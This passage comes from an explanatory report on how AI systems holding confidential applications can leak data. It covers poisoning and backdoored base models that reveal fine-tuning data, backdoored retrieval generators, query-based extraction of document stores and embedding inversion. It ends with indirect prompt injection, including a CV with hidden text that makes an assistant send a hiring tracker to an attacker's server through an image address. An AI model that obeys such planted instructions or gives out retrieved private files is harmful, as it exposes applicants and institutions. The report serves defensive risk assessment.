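The attacker added 64 poisoned sentences, each repeating the passage followed by zeros. The model learned to predict zeros there, so the true number became an exception, as the correctly labelled picture had. The attacker also chose the passage, because a secret is easier to extract when it follows text that the model predicts poorly, such as computer code. Together these steps cut the median number of guesses from 9,018 to 230. This raised the exposure from 19.9 − 13.1 = 6.8 bits to 19.9 − 7.8 = 12.1 bits. The average exposure over all the secrets rose a little less, from 7.4 to 11.4 bits.

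An applicant usually knows the wording of a funder's form but cannot change it. For an attacker in that weaker position, 64 poisoned sentences raised the average exposure only from 7.4 to 9.2 bits. Whoever writes the form, or supplies the software that generates it, could also choose the wording.

In *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026) made a model reveal private numbers from its training data. The attacker knows only the format of the record, for instance a form that contains a Social Security number. The attacker adds decoy records with the same format but different numbers, constructed so that training makes the model less likely to produce those numbers. Training on the real record makes the true number more likely, and with the alternatives suppressed, the model can fit that record only by memorising it. Anyone who later types in the start of the form may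 get the true number.

Training on a decoy would normally make the model more likely to output the decoy's number. To make ordinary training have the opposite effect, the attacker puts a short string of words and symbols in front of each decoy. The attacker finds this string by searching on a similar model. Attackers using these decoys extracted up to 86% of secrets from language models, and 100% when they also controlled the training process. However, the paper's formal definition draws decoys from numbers that differ from the true one in a limited number of digits. An attacker who doesn't know the number would have to spread decoys across the whole range, and might do worse.

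Training with differential privacy stopped the models from writing out the secrets. But Al Mamun and colleagues could still pick the right number from a list of candidates by measuring how sharply the model's loss rose around each one. This attack requires access to the loss, which a simple chat box does not provide.

### Exposing a whole group

Some attacks don't need to poison each target separately. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Amplifying Membership Exposure via Data Poisoning*, exposed a whole category of pictures at once by adding mislabelled pictures of aeroplanes to the training data. General features such as wings no longer separated aeroplanes from everything else, so the model had to memorise individual pictures. Adding 1,000 poisoned pictures to 10,000 clean ones raised the AUC for identifying which aeroplane pictures were in the training data from 0.69 to 0.93. The attacker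 needs pictures similar to the targets, but not the targets themselves.

A second version uses clean-label poisoning, which leaves the labels correct. The attacker makes tiny changes to a picture of a cat, for example, until the model's internal representation of it resembles that of an aeroplane. A person checking the data would still see a correctly labelled cat. An applicant might attempt this kind of attack. The attacker must know which pretrained component the victim uses to represent its inputs, though many institutions use public ones. Chen and colleagues worked only with images, and it could be harder to alter a proposal in this way without reviewers noticing.

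A party that supplies half of the training data can make it easier to tell which other records a model was trained on. In a test by Tramèr and colleagues, one of two partners gave all its pictures the same label. This raised the share of the other partner's records that could be correctly identified as training data from 9% to 16%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. To find half of those records, the attacker had to wrongly flag 3% of the records that were not in the training data, down from 24% without the poisoning.

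Secure multiparty computation, a form of cryptography that lets two funders train a joint model without seeing each other's data, would not prevent this attack. The dishonest partner can follow the protocol exactly and still supply poisoned data, which the honest partner cannot inspect.

### A base model that gives up its customer's data

The supplier of a base model has more power than any of these attackers. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, showed how a supplier could obtain data that a customer adds later:

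1. The supplier trains the model to obey a secret instruction. Given an opening word, the model must repeat a query from its training data that begins with that word, or decline if there isn't one.
2. The supplier releases the model, which performs about as well as a clean one on standard tests.
3. A customer downloads it and fine-tunes it on private examples, each made up of a query and a response.
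4. The supplier sends the secret instruction to the customer's finished system with one common opening word after another, and collects the replies.

The supplier can build the backdoor before the customer's data exists. The model learns to link the secret instruction with the kind of queries it trained on. Fine-tuning teaches it the customer's queries but leaves the link in place, so the instruction starts to make it output those queries instead of the supplier's.

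Zhang and colleagues tried this on four models with 3 billion to 32 billion weights, using 5,000 private examples each time. The supplier recovered up to 76.3% of the queries word for word. This rose to 94.9% when the supplier knew the opening words, knew how many queries began with each word, and could collect 200 replies for every query. Clean models sometimes leaked queries too, but far fewer. In one comparison, the same instruction extracted 9.1% of the queries from a clean model and 39.6% from a backdoored one.

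The attack depends on whether the fine-tuning software calculates the loss on the whole example or only on the response, a setting the customer may never have looked at. If the loss includes the query, the model learns to predict the query's words and can memorise them. When the researchers left queries out of the loss, the average match between the replies and the private queries fell from 29.8% to 5.2%, and they judged extraction infeasible. Hugging Face's TRL, the popular training library they used, included queries by default.

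In the research office's scoring model, the query would be the proposal and the response would be its score. The office doesn't need that model to write proposals, so it could probably leave them out of the training loss with little downside. This would not protect text used as responses, such as past reviews that the office wants a model to imitate. Zhang and colleagues did not try to extract responses.

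They tried several other countermeasures, with poor results:

- **Testing for the backdoor.** A customer can ask the model for its training queries in ordinary language. This extracted 26.7% of queries from one backdoored model and 4.6% from a clean one, which looks like a clear warning. But when the supplier used a meaningless string as the secret instruction, the same test extracted only 6.2%.
- **Training for longer.** This made the leak worse, because the model memorised more of the private data.
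- **Differential privacy.** It cut the average match from 50.9% to about 1%, but accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 14% to between 1.2% and 4.6%.
- **Safety training.** Adding examples of refusals made one of two models decline more often. The supplier got round this by asking more times and discarding the refusals.

The leak also persisted when the customer trained only a small set of added weights, or compressed the model afterwards.

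The private data in these tests consisted of general instructions, finance questions and mathematics problems. A 10,000-word proposal is much longer, so the model would have many more chances to make errors. However, most errors came near the start of a reply, and once the model had begun a query correctly, it tended to continue that way.

Other work supports the finding that a customer's own training does not reliably remove a backdoor. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a model that reveals its operator's standing instructions when the input reaches a certain length, so a filter has no strange word to catch. After the model was fine-tuned on the unrelated task of sorting news articles, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model sorted articles almost exactly as well as a clean one, so an ordinary performance check would have missed the backdoor.

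*Malice in Agentland* (2025) likewise found that backdoors in base models survived extensive fine-tuning on clean data. It also tested a detector that looks for suspicious changes in the weights. The detector raised very many false alarms because it had learned to treat one style of conversation as normal and flagged legitimate tasks in another.

Someone who downloads a model will have difficulty finding such a backdoor. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) points out that they typically cannot inspect the training data or compare the weights with the original, and can only try inputs and look at the outputs. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes a way to clean a model without finding the backdoor's trigger. The user trains a second backdoor into the model, using a known trigger, and then trains it out. If the two backdoors use the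 same internal mechanisms, removing the known one should also weaken the hidden one.

A supplier can also attack through the code that comes with many downloaded models, which the customer runs during fine-tuning. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes malicious code that picks out items such as passwords and phone numbers from the training data and makes the model memorise them. Keeping the data on the institution's own machines does not prevent this, because the code runs there too.

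Some institutions also merge a downloaded model with their own by combining the two sets of weights. *Be Cautious When Merging Unfamiliar LLMs* (2025) shows that if the downloaded model was trained to reveal private information, the merged model can reveal it too.

### An assistant that gives out the passages it retrieves

An assistant with a poisoned model can leak private text from its document store even if the model was not trained on that text. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Extraction Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Backdoors*, put a backdoor in the *generator*, the model that writes the answers, by adding poisoned examples to its fine-tuning data. Each example contained some passages, a question and a trigger word, with a target answer that copied the passages. The resulting model answers ordinary questions normally. When a question contains the trigger, it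 copies out whatever passages the search has placed in its prompt, including passages it was not trained on.

Three models served as generators, with poison making up 5% of their fine-tuning data. On average, the attack got them to reveal at least one of the three documents the search had found 81.6%, 96.7% and 94.1% of the time. In one test, 3% poison was nearly as effective as 5%. The models' accuracy on medical questions did not consistently decline. The documents were public medical guidelines and articles, which stood in for private files.

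The backdoor matters most for models that would otherwise rarely repeat their retrieved passages. Before poisoning, the smallest of the three models almost never did so when plainly asked. After poisoning, plain requests without the trigger word worked 16% to 19% of the time in one test, up from 1% or less. An institution with a poisoned generator might therefore leak files to people who don't know about the backdoor.

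Telling the model not to repeat its passages lowered the attack's success rate only from 97.0% to 94.6%. A filter that blocked close copies reduced it to zero. But Peng and colleagues also trained a version that paraphrases the passages, and it still succeeded 43% of the time with the filter on. The valuable part of a research proposal is usually the idea, so leaking a good paraphrase may do as much damage as leaking the original text.

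The attacker receives only what the search returns for each question. If the office checks a reviewer's permissions before retrieving anything, the backdoor cannot release files that the reviewer isn't allowed to see. But if the search covers the whole archive for everyone, a reviewer could use the backdoor to extract files one topic at a time.

### Poisoning that changes answers without leaking records

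Most research on poisoned document stores concerns wrong answers. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies 64 papers on attacks. The main attack in 42 of them plants material before the search, usually to change what the system says, while the main attack in 16 tries to extract private content.

In one such test, Fernandez, Neupane and colleagues attacked BarkPlug, a chatbot that Mississippi State University researchers built to answer questions about the campus (*Poison Attacks and Adversarial Prompts Against an Informed University Virtual Assistant*, 2024). They placed one doctored document among the files the chatbot searches. Then they asked it three questions, about financial aid, parking and a professor's research, and began each with a few extra words that matched the doctored document. The search returned that document, and BarkPlug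 gave misleading answers based on it. A score for how closely its answers matched the correct ones fell by 18% to 35%.

The test altered answers but did not reveal anyone's records. It was also very small, and an ordinary visitor would have no reason to type the extra words. How easily the document reached the model is more worrying for the research office. The BarkPlug team had access to the chatbot's files, but the office automatically adds every applicant's upload to its document store, so an applicant would not need that access.

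The best-known recent result on poisoning also concerns altered behaviour. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, examined how many poisoned documents a backdoor requires. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when their training data included 250 such documents, but none did so reliably with 100.

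In these experiments, 250 documents were enough to poison both the smallest and the largest models, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. For the largest models, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models much harder to poison. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests after a trigger, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. In another test, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

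None of these backdoors leaked data. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and that the attacker's main difficulty is getting chosen documents into the training data. The work on backdoored generators doesn't settle whether a fixed number of poisoned examples would be enough to cause a leak, because Peng and colleagues reported for only one dataset how success changed with the percentage of poisoned data. If a fixed number is enough, a funder could not rely on the size of its archive to dilute the poison.

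### Which attackers could do this to a real institution?

All the leaks described here happened in experiments that researchers set up. The table lists the access an attacker would need to carry out each attack on a real institution.

| Attack | Before or during training | After training | Most plausible attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled copies of one record | The record itself and control over labels | Scores with confidence values | Someone who prepares the training data |
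| Poison around a secret number | The form's wording and a way to add text | Probabilities for chosen text | A contractor or partner who supplies text |
| Poisoning half of a joint dataset | A full share in joint training | The joint model | A dishonest partner institution |
| Backdoored base model | Control of the model before release | A way to send it questions | A supplier, or someone who republishes a model |
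| Backdoored generator | About 3% to 5% of the fine-tuning data | An account on the assistant | A data supplier with an account, or an accomplice |

An ordinary applicant would struggle to carry out most of these attacks. To attack the office's scoring model with mislabelled copies, a rival would have to submit the chemist's proposal several times and get reviewers to give it the wrong score. The copies would look like plagiarism well before then. A model that learns to write from the raw text of submissions is an easier target, because nobody has to label the text. The 64 poisoned sentences would roughly fit into one long proposal, although anyone who read it would notice the repetition. The applicant would then need detailed access to the model, which a funder has little reason to give.

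Staff who prepare the training data could do much more, but many of them can already open the files. Poisoning makes more sense for a contractor who labels or writes examples without access to the rest of the archive. The contractor could add the few hundred examples that a backdoored generator requires, then use the finished assistant through an ordinary reviewer's account.

A partner in federated learning is also well placed to carry out this attack, because it chooses its own data and nobody else sees it. Al Mamun and colleagues found that a single malicious participant could extract up to 100% of honest participants' secrets from language models. Funders that know and audit one another may accept this risk, but the risk would be greater in an open consortium.

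The backdoored base model is the most serious of these threats, since the supplier needs no access to the institution's data and need not know who will use the model. A stranger who uploads a modified copy of a popular model to a public website also has much less reputation to lose than a large company would. Victims are not hard to find, because developers often name the base model they used. Zhang and colleagues show that if developers don't name it, the supplier can still identify it by having trained in a second secret prompt that produces a recognisable reply. In tests, two fine-tuned models gave that reply 99% and 81% of the time.

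The supplier still needs access to the finished model. Anyone could use a public chatbot that a university has fine-tuned on student enquiries, but the supplier would need an accomplice with an account to use the research office's internal assistant.

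## Can outsiders recover files from an assistant's document store?

Someone with an account on an assistant may be able to get files out of it without a poisoned model. The right questions can make an untampered model repeat passages that the document search has placed in its prompt. A thief without an account may instead steal the stored embeddings and turn them back into text.

### Extraction by asking

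An extraction query has two parts. The first steers the search towards certain passages, and the second tells the model to write out whatever the search returns. A reviewer with an account on the research office's assistant might describe a process for recovering lithium, then ask for all the supplied material word for word. The description gives the search something useful to match. If the reviewer left out the request, the model would use the passages to write an ordinary answer, which might reveal only a little of each.

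One query returns only a few passages, so the attacker repeats the request with new descriptions. Random descriptions soon become inefficient, because the search keeps returning passages the attacker already has. *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents SECRET, an attack that uses each leaked document to find similar ones. It starts with a random piece of ordinary text, such as a paragraph from Wikipedia. When a document leaks, a language model blends its content with details from another random text, and the attacker uses the result as the next description. This description is similar enough to the leaked document to return related files, but different enough to return new ones. When these searches return nothing new, the attacker goes back to random text. In one test, random text alone recovered 32.5% of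 a store of medical conversations, and adding the search for similar documents raised this to 52.2%.

### Six attacks compared

Earlier tests of such attacks used different data, models and measures, so their results were hard to compare. Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, ran six attacks under the same conditions. They built document stores from four public collections: conversations between patients and doctors, internal emails from the energy company Enron, text from Harry Potter, and encyclopedia entries about Pokémon. They used three embedding models of different sizes (MiniLM, GTE-base and BGE-large) and four models to write the answers, all old by the standards of late 2026 (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and small versions of Llama and Qwen).

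The attacks differ mainly in how they steer the search. Five of them add the same request to copy the passages, while the sixth, IKEA, only asks ordinary questions. To measure how well each attack explores a store, Qi and colleagues calculate

retrieval score = different passages retrieved / all passages retrieved.

If 200 queries return ten passages each, and 500 of those 2,000 passages are distinct, the score is 25%. A high score means the attacker wastes few queries on repeats. The score doesn't measure how much of the store has leaked. The table shows the average scores across the four collections, with and without a similarity threshold, a defence that discards passages too unlike the query.

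| Attack | How it steers the search | No defence | Similarity threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random text | Random sentences from a language model | 11.7% | 6.0% |
| Random tokens | Random words and word fragments strung together | 20.3% | 11.2% |
| Random embedding | Words chosen to match the embedding of a random Wikipedia sentence | 56.9% | 28.7% |
| DGEA | Words chosen to land far from everything already extracted | 60.9% | 24.0% |
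| CopyBreak | New topics, alternating with text that might come before or after a leaked passage | 26.5% | 22.4% |
| IKEA | Ordinary questions, with more on topics that have yielded something | 24.5% | 31.3% |

DGEA scored highest when the target had no defence, but only if the attacker had the same embedding model as the target. CopyBreak and IKEA, which use natural sentences, worked about as well with a different embedding model as with the same one. This may explain why He and colleagues, whose attacker does not know the target's embedding model, found that moving away from everything already extracted worked very badly.

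Qi and colleagues also measured how closely the answers matched the retrieved passages in wording and meaning, and how often a query extracted any real information from the store. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini copied passages more closely than the smaller models did because they follow instructions better. A more capable model could therefore make an assistant leak more, unless it is also trained to refuse such requests.

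How an institution divides its files also affects what attackers can recover. They obtained the least private information per word retrieved when text was cut into passages of equal length, as the research office does, and the most when files were stored as a network of short facts, such as a patient's name linked to an illness.

### How four defences fared

*Query blocking* uses a second language model to read each query and reject any that seem to seek copies of the files. In tests by Qi and colleagues, it stopped most queries from the five attacks that openly ask for copies, but it did not stop the IKEA attack, whose questions look like ordinary users' questions.

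A *system instruction* tells the model not to reveal raw or private text from the store. This adds almost no overhead, and it made most of the attacks less successful. IKEA was again the exception, because the model rarely refused its questions.

The *similarity threshold* did the most to limit what the search returned. Queries from DGEA and the random-embedding attack typically had a similarity of about 0.2 to the passages they retrieved, compared with about 0.4 for CopyBreak and IKEA, so a threshold of 0.3 cut the scores of the first two sharply and had less effect on the others. IKEA's score in the table rose, which can happen because the threshold also reduces the total number of passages retrieved. A threshold of 0.5 or more stopped nearly every attack, but the search then missed many passages that ordinary users needed.

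*Summarising* means asking the model for the shortest summary that answers the query. It reduced copying under every attack, but by varying amounts. For the random-token attack on a set of Vietnamese medical questions, it cut the overlap in wording between answers and passages from 100 to about 4 on a 100-point scale. On Chinese medical conversations, the overlap fell only from 61 to 36.

IKEA gets past these defences most easily, but it also copies the least text word for word. The answers it obtained scored 2 or lower for overlap in wording on the Vietnamese and Chinese data, even with no defence. However, a paraphrase can still give away the idea in a proposal.

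An institution could also have a language model rewrite the whole store in advance, so that the assistant never receives the original wording. In a test on the Harry Potter and Pokémon collections, this protected the text better than summarising or a system instruction did. Qi and colleagues estimate that rewriting 112,000 medical conversations would cost about $217, and 517,000 emails about $6,100. Each job would take more than ten days. They consider this impractical on a large scale, though a big funder could easily afford it. The larger drawback for a funder is that its assistant could no longer quote what an applicant wrote.

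### Stronger attacks

He et al. tested SECRET on four models instructed not to disclose their documents. One store held 1,000 medical conversations and returned ten per query, so extracting them all would take at least 100 queries.

| Model | Extracted after 100 queries | Extracted after about 300 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.9% | 34.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29.7% | 48.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 28.8% | 45.7% |
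| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.7% | 49.4% |

Five other attacks extracted nothing from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o mini under the same instructions, and at most 18% from the other two models. SECRET did better partly because it first uses a language model to search for wording that the target will follow. A system instruction that stops known attacks may therefore give an institution false confidence.

Other defences weakened SECRET without stopping it. A similarity threshold strict enough to remove about half of the relevant documents still let it extract 24.6% of the store in 100 queries. Mixing in an equal amount of public text reduced the final share extracted to 33.5%. One program for detecting malicious prompts caught the versions of SECRET aimed at two of the models, but it also flagged 96.1% of a set of complicated, harmless prompts. Filters that compare the answer with the stored text caught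 nothing, because the attacker could ask for the text in a lightly disguised form.

Rewriting the retrieved passages before the model saw them had a more mixed effect. Rephrasing cut the share extracted from 45.5% to 36.7%. Summarising cut it to zero, but the measure counted only close copies, and the summaries remained very close in meaning to the originals. A language model acting as judge also preferred the answers based on summaries only about 20% of the time.

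*ALDEN* (Lyu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that hides a request to copy stored passages inside what reads like an ordinary question, such as a patient asking for advice. The attacker collects keywords from the leaked passages, uses them to estimate which topics the store covers, and then asks about the topics that have come up least. With 250 queries, the attack extracted between 594 and 688 different passages from a medical store, depending on the model, compared with 419 to 475 for the best earlier attack. When the attacker sought personal details such as phone numbers and email addresses, 62% to 92% of the queries to the medical store revealed at least one.

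Lyu and colleagues found that summarising the retrieved passages did little to stop ALDEN, which seems to contradict what He and colleagues found. The two teams may disagree mainly because they define a leak differently. A summary can keep someone's phone number without copying any of the sentences around it.

These experiments used public or synthetic data in systems the researchers had built. Evidence from real products comes mostly from custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions and files. He et al. cite one study that found leaks in 618 of 1,331 custom GPTs. The leaks exposed 3,645 files, including a bank's internal audit records. He et al. know of few public reports of criminals extracting a document store in this way, but point out that organisations rarely publish the logs that would show it.

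### Testing whether a document is in the store

A rival who already has a copy of the chemist's proposal might only want to know whether the office holds it. To test whether the office had trained a model on the proposal, the rival would need membership inference, usually with shadow models. Testing a document store can be much simpler, because the assistant's search will normally find the proposal if it is there.

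*Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on retrieval systems, describes several such tests. In one, the attacker blanks out some words in the document and asks the assistant to fill them in, which it should do well if it has just retrieved the full text. In another, the attacker asks about the document's subject and checks how closely the answer resembles the document. A close match can mislead, because the model may know the subject from its training or may have retrieved a similar document. A newer method corrects for this by comparing the answers with those of a reference system. He and colleagues also mention a test that uses natural questions, which would be hard for a filter to distinguish from normal use.

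A positive result would reveal that the chemist applied, just as membership inference on the scoring model would. Deleting every stored copy of the proposal would end this exposure, but deletion can fail. Tran and colleagues cite a demonstration in which Microsoft's Copilot assistant revealed content from a supposedly deleted confidential document.

### Turning embeddings back into text

An institution that gives embeddings to an outside company may expose the contents of its files, even if it keeps the files themselves. An embedding contains no words, but similar texts have similar embeddings, so a thief can search for the original by looking for the text whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the stolen one.

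There are far too many possible texts to try them all. In 2023, John Morris and colleagues introduced *vec2text*, which finds a good candidate by making a guess and repeatedly correcting it:

1. The attacker collects millions of ordinary passages, computes their embeddings, and trains a model to predict the text from the embedding.
2. This model turns the stolen embedding into a first guess at the text.
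3. The attacker computes the embedding of the guess and compares it with the stolen one.
4. A second model, the corrector, receives both embeddings, the difference between them and the guess, and writes an improved version.
5. The attacker repeats steps 3 and 4 until the similarity stops rising.

The first guess often gets the subject right but not the wording. The corrector can improve it because the difference between the two embeddings shows how the guess's meaning is off. In its best setting, vec2text recovered 92% of 32-token inputs exactly. A token is a word or part of a word, so each input was roughly 24 words long.

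Newer embedding models have since joined or replaced those used in the 2023 tests. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained vec2text to attack two commercial models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, and an older open model, GTR-base. They tested 800 texts in each of five categories, with each text 60 to 80 characters long, or about a dozen words. The table shows the share of texts the attack recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and stray spaces.

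| Type of text | OpenAI | Mistral | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short pieces of computer code | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

The health-related texts were requests people had typed to a chatbot, not medical records. Many may follow a common pattern, such as a question about the symptoms of an illness, which would make them easier to guess. Elaasar and Lopes did not test the attack without the real embedding, so some of its success may come from predicting common phrases. Scientific prose in a proposal is probably more like the Wikipedia passages, where exact recovery was much rarer.

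These figures are lower than the 92% from 2023, but they don't show that newer embeddings are safer. Elaasar and Lopes allowed at most five rounds of correction and kept only one guess at each round. In *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran the original attack on GTR-base and scored 93 out of 100 for overlap in wording on one set of Wikipedia passages. Elaasar and Lopes scored 29 with the same embedding model and measure, but on different passages. The gap still suggests that training and settings matter a great deal, and that a determined attacker could do better than Elaasar and Lopes did.

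Vec2text requires separate training for each embedding model. For the OpenAI model, this took Elaasar and Lopes about two and a half days on five graphics processors. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) presents an attack called *ZSinvert* that avoids this step. An ordinary language model generates possible next words, and the attacker keeps the partial texts whose embeddings are closest to the stolen one. When the text is complete, the attacker asks the language model for similar sentences and repeats the search. Another model can then tidy up the wording. The attacker has to train this model, but only once, and can reuse it for any embedding model.

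ZSinvert recovers the content of a text better than its exact wording. From the embedding of an email congratulating someone on becoming a managing director, it produced clumsy sentences that still mentioned the congratulations, the promotion and the abbreviation "MD". Zhang and colleagues tested it on Enron emails with four embedding models, and GPT-4 judged that 82% to 92% of the reconstructions revealed some information about the original. This is a generous standard, since revealing only the subject of an email could count. Reconstructing each email took about 30 seconds on a single graphics processor.

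Both attacks have limits. The attacker must know which embedding model the institution used and be able to run it, although many institutions use public models. The Enron test used only the first 32 tokens of each email. In a separate test on web passages of up to 128 tokens, ZSinvert recovered roughly half of the words at every length, but the recovered text's similarity to the stolen embedding fell from 0.81 for the shortest texts to 0.73 for the longest. Elaasar and Lopes did not measure how often their attack recovered names or numbers, which are often the most sensitive parts of an application.

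### Protecting embeddings

The simplest defence adds random noise to every number in an embedding, kept small enough for search to still work. In a GTR-base embedding, which has 768 numbers and a vector length of 1, a typical number is about 0.036, so noise of 0.01 changes it moderately and noise of 0.1 is much larger than the number itself. Zhang and colleagues found that noise of 0.01 hardly affected ZSinvert. Noise of 0.1 cut its success by about 30% to 50%, but earlier tests had shown that search stops working almost entirely at that level.

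Multiplying all the embeddings by a secret number is even less useful. It changes their length but not their direction, so the attacker can undo it by scaling each one back to length 1.

Feng and colleagues propose SHAQ, a method that replaces a document's stored embedding with embeddings of questions the document could answer. A language model writes a varied set of questions, and SHAQ stores the embeddings of ten of them in random order, with a separate record of which document each belongs to. A user's question should match one of them, and the software then fetches the right document. A thief who inverts a stored embedding recovers a question about the document rather than its text.

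The table compares this with noise of 0.01, using averages over ten collections of text. Both measures range from 0 to 1. The first is the overlap between the words that vec2text recovered and those in the original. The second is a standard search score, which is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the results.

| Protection | Words recovered | Search score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.43 |
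| Noise of 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| SHAQ | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| SHAQ, when the attacker knows how it works | 0.34 | 0.42 |

SHAQ lowers search quality only slightly on average, but the effect varies. The search score fell from 0.41 to 0.34 on a collection of arguments and counterarguments, but rose from 0.24 to 0.28 on a set of scientific claims. Feng and colleagues tested only vec2text, and for this comparison they shortened the documents to 32 tokens. ZSinvert, which handles noise much better than vec2text, might also recover more from the stored questions. The questions can also reveal what a document says. Between 48% and 80% of a document's words appeared somewhere in its ten questions, and a good question about an unpublished proposal may reveal its main idea.

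Another approach is to encrypt the embeddings and search them without decrypting them. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists retrieval based on *homomorphic encryption*, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers, among the defences for document stores. In principle, the search need not become less accurate, because it compares the real embeddings, but the calculations are much slower. This approach would protect the office from a thief at the company hosting its embeddings, as long as the thief did not also get the key. It would not protect against someone who recovers files by asking the assistant questions.

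### What the research office's assistant would reveal

The office's archive contains 200,000 passages. If the assistant retrieves ten at a time, a reviewer would need at least 20,000 queries to extract them all, and far more because some passages would repeat. That many queries should stand out in the office's logs. The 300 or so queries in the SECRET tests could retrieve at most about 3,000 passages, or 1.5% of the archive.

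The chemist's proposal has only 40 passages. A reviewer who knew its subject could in theory retrieve all of them with four queries, though some of the results would probably come from similar proposals. A few dozen questions about battery recycling would not look suspicious from someone who reviews battery research. Even if the office blocked every request for copies, the reviewer could ask what method the chemist proposes, how much it costs and what the early results were. Staff need answers to the same questions, so the assistant can't refuse them based on their wording. It has to check who is asking and search only the files that person may see.

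Someone who stole the embeddings would not face a limit on queries. To find the chemist's passages, the thief could embed a phrase such as "battery recycling" and look for the closest matches. ZSinvert takes 30 seconds to process a 32-token text. At that rate, it would process 40 passages in 20 minutes and the whole archive in about 69 days on one graphics processor, but the office's 250-word passages are about ten times as long as those texts. They are also more than twice as long as any text in the ZSinvert tests, so the recovered text would probably be less accurate. The thief might learn which problem the chemist is working on and the general approach, but would be less likely to recover an exact budget or a full experimental procedure.

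Text is easier to recover if the office cuts its files into smaller pieces. Some institutions might store single sentences to make searches more precise, and each piece would then fall in the range of lengths where vec2text works best. Short records such as reviewers' comments, job titles or notes on a candidate are already in that range.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that sharing embeddings with another company is equivalent to sharing the documents. The evidence for long passages is too thin to show this, but treating the two as equivalent is a sensible rule when the office decides who may hold a copy.

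## Can one submitted file make an AI system send out others?

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker submits a file that contains instructions and waits for someone with more access to open it with an AI assistant. Checking who is asking stops a reviewer from reading a competitor's files, but it doesn't stop this attack, because the person asking is an honest member of staff who is allowed to see those files.

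### Why a model may obey a file

To answer a question about a file, the software combines the institution's standing instructions, the user's question and the file's text into a single prompt. Markers can separate the parts, but the model has only learned to respect them through training and does not always do so. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) traces the problem to language models' ability to follow instructions written in ordinary language, which is also what makes them useful. They may follow such instructions wherever they appear in the prompt. Their output also varies between runs, so an instruction that fails once may work the next time.

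Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types part of a database command into a web form and poorly written software runs it. Programmers can prevent that attack by sending the command and the form's contents to the database separately. A language model has no equally strict separation between instructions and data. iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed* reports that Australia's signals intelligence agency considers the problem unfixable and urges controls on the software around the model.

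The instructions can also be invisible to staff. A PDF stores each piece of text with its size, colour and position. A person sees the finished page, while software usually extracts the stored text, including any that is white on a white background or too small to read. A model may therefore process text in a CV that the recruiter cannot see. Researchers call planting instructions in a document *indirect* prompt injection, because the attacker does not type them into the system directly.

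### The three conditions for theft

A hidden instruction in a submitted file can make an AI system leak other files only when the system has all three parts of Willison's "lethal trifecta": private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Systems that process applications almost always have the first two, because they exist to hold confidential files and accept new ones from strangers.

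The way data gets out is easier to overlook, since it doesn't require email. When a browser loads an image from a website, it sends the image's address to that site's server, which normally keeps a record of it. The address can include almost any text after the name of the site. If a model writes an image address that ends in "budget-84000", whoever runs the site learns the budget as soon as a browser tries to load the image, even if the image doesn't exist.

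By June 2025, Willison had listed more than a dozen products in which researchers had found this kind of weakness, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The suppliers fixed almost all of these weaknesses promptly, usually by blocking the route through which the data had left. This stops that particular attack, but the model may still follow hidden instructions, so the files are protected only until someone finds another route.

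### A CV that exposed a hiring tracker

Notion, a program for shared notes and databases, has had this problem more than once. In September 2025, a day after Notion released a version with AI agents, Abi Raghuram reported that a PDF with hidden text could make the agent collect a company's client names and revenue figures and put them into a web search that passed them to the attacker. Willison concluded in *The Hidden Risk in Notion 3.0 AI Agents* that anyone persuaded to summarise an innocent-looking PDF might give away their team's private data.

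A second attack involved application materials. PromptArmor's *Notion AI*, published in January 2026 by a firm that looks for security flaws in AI products, describes it in four steps:

1. A recruiter uploads a candidate's CV to a chat with the assistant. The CV looks normal but contains hidden text.
2. The recruiter has the hiring tracker open, a document with notes on all the candidates, and asks the assistant to help update the notes on this one.
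3. Following the hidden text, the assistant gathers the text of the whole tracker, attaches it to a web address the attacker controls, and inserts an "image" with that address into the tracker.
4. The recruiter's browser tries to load the image, and the attacker reads the tracker's contents in the server's records.

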